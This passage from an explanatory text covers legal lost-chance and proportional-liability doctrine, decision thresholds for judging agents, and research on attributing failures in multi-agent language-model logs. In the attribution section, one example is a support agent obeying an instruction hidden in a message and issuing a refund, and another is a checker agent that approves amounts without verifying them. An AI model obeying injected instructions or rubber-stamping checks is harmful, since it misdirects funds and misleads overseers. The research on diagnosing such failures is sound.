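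Lord Nicholls, dissenting, argued that losing a 45% chance of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% chance. The all-or-nothing rule is based on the assumption that a past event either happened or did not, so he thought it a poor fit for hypothetical events, such as what would have happened with proper treatment. Courts had already awarded damages for other lost chances, including to a woman wrongly deprived of her chance to win a beauty competition and to clients whose solicitors missed a deadline for going to court.

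The majority worried about how such a rule would work in practice. According to CMS, Lord Phillips thought that "a robust test which produces rough justice" might be preferable to one that courts would struggle to apply. Baroness Hale feared that compensation for lost chances would make personal injury law complex and unpredictable.

Statistics were hard to apply because, as Lord Nicholls acknowledged, they show how other patients fared, not whether this patient would have survived. Tian and Pearl's bounds show how much they can establish. If 100 patients have delayed treatment and 100 otherwise identical patients have prompt treatment, the percentages from the case imply that 75 of the first group and 58 of the second die within ten years. For a delayed patient who dies in that time, the probability that prompt treatment would have made the difference lies between (75 − 58)/75 = 0.23 and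 42/75 = 0.56. This interval includes one half, so the percentages alone don't settle whether the claim meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If delay never helps anyone, the probability is 0.23 and the claim clearly fails.

In 2008, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed compensation in a similar case, *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, in which a patient with a less than even chance of surviving cancer had died. The jury awarded $328,125 for the lost chance, according to Medical Economics. Under the court's formula, a doctor pays in proportion to how much the negligence reduced the patient's chances. With the percentages from *Gregg*, the doctor would pay 42 − 25 = 17% of the value of the full loss.

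If all 100 delayed patients could claim 17% of a full loss, the doctor would pay for 17 full losses, which matches the number of deaths the delay caused, assuming it never saves anyone. If only the families of the 75 who die can claim, paying each 17% covers only 75 × 0.17 = 12.75 losses. Paying each 17/75, or about 23%, would bring the total to 17. This 23% is the probability of necessity once the patient has died, while 17% is the increase in risk before the outcome is known.

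The two numbers differ even more for the late braker, where the lost chance of safety is 0.40 and the probability of necessity is between 0.67 and 0.80. If the injury cost $100,000, the manufacturer would owe $40,000 in proportion to the first, $67,000 to $80,000 in proportion to the second, or the full amount under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Partial liability

A defendant can also be held liable in proportion to its causal contribution, a rule that Kaiserman (2016) defends for tort law in *Cause and Context*. He prefers it to holding a defendant fully liable whenever its wrongdoing contributed significantly to the harm, because that threshold makes liability drop from 100% to 0% at an arbitrary point. Under the proportional rule, a defendant that contributed to degree 0.4 pays 40% of the loss.

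He calculates an event's degree of contribution by dividing the probability of the harm, given that event and the relevant background facts, by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the events that jointly caused the harm. A correction to *Partial Liability* (2017), the published version of the argument, gives an example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which makes the shares 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 and 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18.

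In one of Kaiserman's cases, two companies neglect their equipment and each starts a small fire. Neither fire would have done much damage alone, but they merge and burn down Greta's house. If the larger company contributed to degree 0.4, it owes Greta 40% of her losses. If each fire had been large enough to destroy the house by itself, each company would have been a full cause, and Greta could have recovered all her losses from either company, but not from both.

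The main objection is that if the smaller company is bankrupt, Greta must bear the other 60% herself, even though the larger company could easily afford it. Kaiserman agrees that this is unjust, but he thinks that tort law exists to correct wrongs between particular people and that spreading the cost of misfortune is the state's job. This reply will not satisfy those who want tort law to protect victims as well.

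Proportional payment removes the sudden drop at the cut-off, but every measurement error then changes the payment a little. If a share of 0.90 should have been 0.85, a rule with a cut-off at one half gives the same result either way, while a proportional rule overcharges the defendant by 5% of the loss.

Kaiserman also says explicitly that his proposal does not cover cases where the causal facts are uncertain. A 40% share in a known joint cause is different from a 40% chance of having been the only cause. Reading a probability of necessity of 0.67 as a 67% share of the causing confuses the two.

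### Setting cut-offs by the cost of error

The right cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent really did what it is accused of, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a true one. Accusing the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and clearing it has an expected cost of pM. Accusing is better when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation and a missed one are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, as in civil courts. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 0.91.

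Leaving the question open also carries a loss, D, such as the expense of further investigation or the risk of keeping a dangerous car on the road. The investigator should accuse the agent when (1 − p)F is below D, clear it when pM is below D, and otherwise leave the question open. With F = 10, M = 5 and D = 2, the investigator should accuse when p is above 0.80, clear when p is below 0.40, and leave the question open in between. A verdict of insufficient evidence is useful only if D is small enough. If D were 4, leaving the question open would never be the best choice, and the single cut-off of 10/15 = 0.67 would apply.

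The late braker's interval of 0.67 to 0.80 is entirely above one half, but not above this example's cut-off of 0.80. The same evidence can be enough for a civil claim but too weak for a decision where false accusations do more harm. Cano Córdoba makes a similar point about criminal and civil standards of proof, and says that everyone involved should ideally agree on the cut-offs beforehand. Otherwise, an investigator who has seen the quotients could choose a cut-off to get the verdict they want. In the traffic study, the car that ignores pedestrians would have been classified as intentionally harmful if the upper cut-off had been 0.50 instead of 0.75.

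These formulas require a probability, and the intention quotient isn't one. A quotient of 0.75 does not mean that the agent is 75% likely to have intended the outcome. Relating the quotient to a probability would require testing many agents with known aims and counting how many harmful and harmless ones pass the cut-off. Suppose 90% of harmful agents and 5% of harmless ones pass. If one agent in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 agents, 90 harmful and 495 harmless ones pass, so only about 15% of the positive verdicts would be right. The traffic study has only three agents, which is too few to estimate these rates.

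In civil cases, English courts keep the cut-off for past events at more likely than not, however serious the allegation. For future harm, the UK Supreme Court held in *In re S-B (Children)* (2009) that the necessary probability depends on how grave the harm is, so a small risk that a child will be killed can justify immediate action when a small risk that the child will miss school may not. Similarly, an investigator could suspend a car on evidence too weak to hold its manufacturer liable for a past collision.

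### Why insufficient evidence is not exoneration

A court that must end a dispute has to answer yes or no even when the facts are uncertain. In the rest of his passage, reprinted in the Malay Mail (2025), Lord Hoffmann says that a fact a party fails to prove is "treated as not having happened". *In re B (Children)* adds that an unproved allegation cannot be the basis for claiming that a child is now at risk of the same harm.

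An earlier stage of *In re S-B (Children)* shows how much information this can discard. One of two parents had injured a child, and the judge was 60% satisfied that it was the father. According to the National Archives' *S-B (Children)*, the mother's lawyers argued that the court therefore had to name the father as the perpetrator, which would absolve the mother. Yet by the judge's figure, there was a 40% chance that she had done it.

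An accident investigator does not have to round 0.40 down to 0, and the car that ignores pedestrians shows why that would be a mistake. After 100 scenarios, the program's verdict on this car was "not enough evidence", although there was a good deal of evidence by then. The car had ample control, and its quotient had stopped changing. Cano Córdoba had designed it as a reckless driver, and he expects such agents to have middling quotients. More scenarios would not have changed the verdict, because the rule's only findings are intentional and non-intentional behaviour, and the car fits neither.

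The product of the scope and quotient can still show how much avoidable risk such an agent created, measured as the average risk above the minimum. For the recorded collision, it was 0.18 × 0.73 = 0.13. An agent can create substantial risk even when the evidence indicates non-intentional behaviour. For example, an agent with complete control and a quotient of 0.25 makes the outcome 25 percentage points more likely than necessary.

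Treating an undecided case as an acquittal would also reward agents and manufacturers for poor records. If a car's recorder fails just before a collision, the scope of what remains may be too low for a verdict, and the manufacturer would benefit from the failure. An investigator can avoid this by giving the reason for a verdict of insufficient evidence. If the record is incomplete, the investigator should recover the missing data or require better logging. If the agent had little control, the investigator should look at earlier decisions, such as the choice to send the car out on ice. If the agent had control but its quotient was middling, recklessness is still undecided, and the manufacturer may have to change the car before it drives again.

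## Finding the responsible step in logs of language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, one agent might plan, another browse the web, another run code and another check the result. If the team returns a wrong answer, its developers want to find out which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The log may contain more than a hundred messages, most of which look reasonable.

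A team of language models has no table of transition probabilities like the crosswalk car's. The team's states are long texts, so nobody can list them all and solve for the highest and lowest risk. An investigator can instead read the log, have a language model read it, or restart the agents from some point in the log and see whether they fail again.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. It has 184 logs in which agents failed to answer a question that required web searches, file reading or calculation. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a new team for each question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps, with an average of about 50.

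Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, recording one agent, one step and a reason for each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o look for the labelled agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, but its average accuracy of 14.2% was hardly better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. These averages cover short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the question. On logs with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the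 labelled steps.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method attributed the most failures to the browsing agent, as the experts did. Developers can use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to determine which agent caused a particular failure.

### Scores in late 2026

The later paper *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the log into a graph that links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. The model writes down what each subtask should have produced and works backwards from the subtasks that failed. It rules out a candidate step if the error came from an earlier step or if a later step corrected it.

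*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the step where the failure became visible. It traces back the information used in that step and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a dependency graph, but it gives the model the correct answer to the question.

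All the methods below were tested on the full Who&When benchmark, and only an exact match on the first guess counts as correct. The figures are percentages. "Long" refers to the 58 logs from hand-designed teams, and "short" to the other 126.

| Method | Sees the answer | Agent, long | Agent, short | Step, long | Step, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | no | 12.0 | 29.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
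| Step by step (2025) | no | 32.8 | 26.0 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | no | 72.4 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | no | 74.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | yes | 77.6 | 76.8 | 29.3 | 52.0 |
| *DCFA*, best of six models | yes | – | – | 24.1 | 53.2 |
| FAMAS (repeated replays) | yes | 62.1 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 23.8 |

Without being given the correct answer to the task, a model can now find the exact responsible step in 50% of short logs, up from 15%, and in 33% of long ones, up from 9%. Both the earlier and later results used GPT-4o, so the gain comes mainly from the method. Newer models do less well with the old method of reading the log step by step. *ReCast* (2026) tested three of them this way, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Who&When and a later benchmark. They found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and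 the set of logs.

Some published scores do not belong in this table. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) scored 38% at finding the responsible step in short logs, but they used half of the benchmark for training and tested on only 40% of it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit in the agent score, because the same agent may act many times. In a log of a hundred messages, the chosen step can be dozens of steps away from the mistake.

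### Three definitions of the responsible step

Researchers do not agree on what the responsible step is. Suppose a team has to refund a customer $40 and sends $400:

| Step | What happened | What this agent usually does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader copies the amount from the invoice as $400 | Copies it correctly in 80% of runs |
| 2 | The planner passes the amount on | Rechecks the invoice in half of all runs and corrects any error |
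| 3 | The checker approves the amount | Always approves without opening the invoice, although its job is to compare them |
| 4 | The payer sends $400 | Can only send the approved amount |

Three definitions in use name three different steps:

- Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the reader had written $40, the refund would have been right, so this is step 1.
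- *Causal Agent Replay* looks for the last step at which letting the same agent choose again could still have rescued the run. The planner might have rechecked the invoice, but the checker would have approved the amount every time, so this is step 2.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. After step 2, the checker could still have opened the invoice. After its approval, nothing could stop the payment, so this is step 3.

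Depending on the definition, the suggested repair is a more accurate reader, a planner that always rechecks, or a checker that works correctly. Any of the three would have prevented the overpayment.

The third definition depends on which continuations count as feasible. If we include only those that the agents' actual policies could produce, the failure was already inevitable after step 2, because the checker was certain to approve. The second and third definitions then always agree, because the last step at which a different choice could help is also the step after which failure is inevitable. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering what each agent was supposed to do. If one agent makes up a fact and a later verifier should have caught it, they blame the verifier. The experts behind Who&When would normally choose the first agent, so the same score means different things on the two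 benchmarks.

The first definition depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' formal version also changes the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this counts harmless mistakes as decisive. Suppose the refund log had opened with a misspelt greeting. Correcting the spelling and making every later step correct would lead to the right refund, so the greeting would count as the decisive error. Liao and colleagues instead let the rest of the run unfold after the correction. But if the later agents choose their actions again, the reader will probably copy the amount correctly this time, and correcting the greeting would again seem to fix the outcome.

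### Redrawing a step and rerunning the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this problem directly. For each step in the log, the program does the following:

1. It keeps all earlier steps as recorded.
2. It has the same language model choose this step again, from the same instructions and message history, and runs everything afterwards afresh.
3. It repeats this many times and calculates how far the failure rate falls below that of the recorded run, with a confidence interval.

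In the refund example, redrawing step 1 gives a failure only if the reader makes the mistake again and the planner again fails to recheck, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The full results are:

| Redrawn from | Failure rate | Fall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Step 1 (reader) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Step 2 (planner) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 (checker) | 1 | 0 |
| Step 4 (payer) | 1 | 0 |

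The greeting appears as responsible as the reader's mistake, although the greeting had no effect on the refund. Redrawing the greeting helps only because the reader and the planner then choose again too, so the size of the fall cannot identify the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that is the planner's step.

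The rule excludes the greeting, but it also does not select the reader, which made the only factual error. Its result can depend on the number of reruns. If the planner rechecked the invoice only once in a hundred runs, 20 reruns of step 2 would show no rescue 82% of the time, and the rule would then select step 1.

Subtracting neighbouring failure rates keeps more of the information. Each rate is the probability of failure just before a step, given the agents' own policies. This is the same quantity as Pπ(s) for the car. The difference between one rate and the next is how much the recorded action raised the risk. The greeting raised it by 0, the reader's mistake by 0.4, the planner's omission by 0.5 and the checker's approval by 0, for a total increase of 0.9.

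The checker gets 0 under this method too, because it approves everything. Redrawing a step can't reveal a fault that an agent commits every time. *Causal Agent Replay* has four other interventions that can reveal such a fault: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the message history, and switching to another language model. Forcing the checker to open the invoice would show that the run could still be saved at step 3.

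For failures that require several errors together, the program also calculates Shapley values. The value of a set of steps is the failure rate when those steps stay as recorded and all the others are redrawn. In one synthetic test, a run fails only if two of its three steps go wrong. The exact total to be divided is 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The failure rate is then 0.09 if both are redrawn, 0.30 if one is, and 1 if neither is. Each step's exact share is

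½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the third. Redrawing one step at a time would have overcounted, because redrawing the first step and everything after it reduces the failure rate by 0.91 and redrawing from the second reduces it by 0.70, a total of 1.61.

In another synthetic test, only the middle step of three mattered, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. These tests show that the program calculates what it is meant to. *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't test the program on a set of real failures, so it doesn't establish that the program finds the step developers would want to repair in one. Its most realistic example is a customer-support agent with simulated tools that obeys an instruction hidden in a message and issues a refund.

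### Reading compared with rerunning

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent that repairs software. Who&When records mainly what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues also recorded what each agent saw before acting, such as its instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and they kept the systems in a form that others can restart. GPT-4o acted as the investigator:

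| Available evidence | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The fuller record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points. Adding the reruns raised it by only 3 more points, or about six of the 220 logs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from the outputs alone.

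This was a limited test of rerunning, though. The program chose up to three suspect steps by reading the log, so it could not find a step it had missed in that reading. It then changed the suspected agent's input to steer it away from the error, and checked only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because many runs would later have failed for other reasons. The reruns therefore tested whether the agent's behaviour improved within those three steps, not whether the task succeeded.

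FAMAS, the last method in the earlier table, runs the whole task many times and analyses how the runs differ. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, it found 41% of the labelled steps in long logs, compared with 29% for their own method. On short logs, it found 24%, compared with 52% for theirs. It also used about 432,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per long log, compared with 55,000 for theirs.

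*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected errors by changing the log and running the agents again. It divides a failed log into separate attempts at the task and identifies a suspected error in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and lets the agents continue to the end, three times per edit. The suspected error counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but make little progress.

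On one group of tasks from Who&When, 16% of 99 edits confirmed the suspicion, 5% partly confirmed it, 21% refuted it and 58% were inconclusive. The agents often did not follow the edited instruction. In one case, the browsing agent received an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page but could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, the method solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. On easier tasks, 35% of edits confirmed the suspicion and 29% were inconclusive.

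A suspicion confirmed by rerunning the agents is better evidence than a language model's opinion that a repair would have worked, which is all that Liao and colleagues' final check provides. But the reruns need a baseline. If the agents would succeed half the time from that point without any edit, an edit that has no effect would still have a 50% chance of producing at least two successes in three runs. Redrawing the step without an edit, as *Causal Agent Replay* does, would provide that baseline.

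### How reliable the labels are

Most of these accuracy figures measure agreement with human experts. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own errors. In five, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

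The experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' logs did not always agree at first. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their initial agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step. They later reached a consensus on every log, though the labels they agreed on could still be wrong.

A method can also score higher by following the experts' conventions. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on long logs from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the guidelines the experts had followed. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for deciding whether the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out is responsible. Such rules are useful if developers share the experts' conventions, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the method identifies causes better.

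A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, addresses some of these problems. *BLADE* (2026) uses parts of it in which researchers inserted errors at known locations. This avoids disputes about where the errors are, but an inserted error is not always the reason a run failed. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's logs have several acceptable answers.

### More than one culprit

A benchmark with one correct answer per log fits some failures badly. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run, as in the refund example, so choosing the earliest is only a convention. The fit is worse in cases of overdetermination, where two independent errors were each enough for failure. Correcting either one alone would not help, so no step meets the first definition, which is the same problem the but-for test has.

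*DCFA* extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one 15-step log, the agents had to find the missing character in a short program. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. The method selected step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have helped without fully solving the problem. A language model estimated these effects, and nobody reran the agents. Reporting only step 12 would leave out the incomplete definitions that led to the invented solution.

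Automated methods also tend to attribute an error to the agent that acted when the problem became visible. Xia and colleagues found that the agents several methods most often selected wrongly were those that verify or retrieve information. These agents were also among those most often responsible, so a method that often selected them would be right fairly often without tracing the error.

### Runs that cannot be repeated

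Commercially hosted language models can give different answers to the same input when rerun, even at the lowest randomness setting, because the order of the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. An investigator who runs a model on their own computer, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, can repeat a run exactly.

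Even a perfect restart doesn't reproduce the random draws of the original run. After a change, the later agents receive different messages and make new random choices. Reruns therefore estimate how often new runs would fail after the change (0.20 for the crosswalk car), not how likely the recorded run would have been to fail with the same change (1/3). To estimate the second probability for language-model agents, an investigator would have to reuse the original random draws after the conversation has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this difficult step to future work.

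Restarting a run from an old log may be impossible. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for their experiments because the logs contain messages but not the saved states of the agents and their tools. They had to run the tasks again and collect new failures. Web pages may also have changed since the original run, so a rerun may test the agents under different conditions.

Tools with lasting effects are harder still to rerun. Every complete rerun of the refund log would send the customer more money. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by using simulated tools, which must respond as the real ones would. An investigator could also stop each rerun just before the first irreversible action. This is enough in the refund example, because the payer always sends the approved amount. But if an agent emails a customer and waits for a reply, the investigator has to guess what the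 customer would have written.
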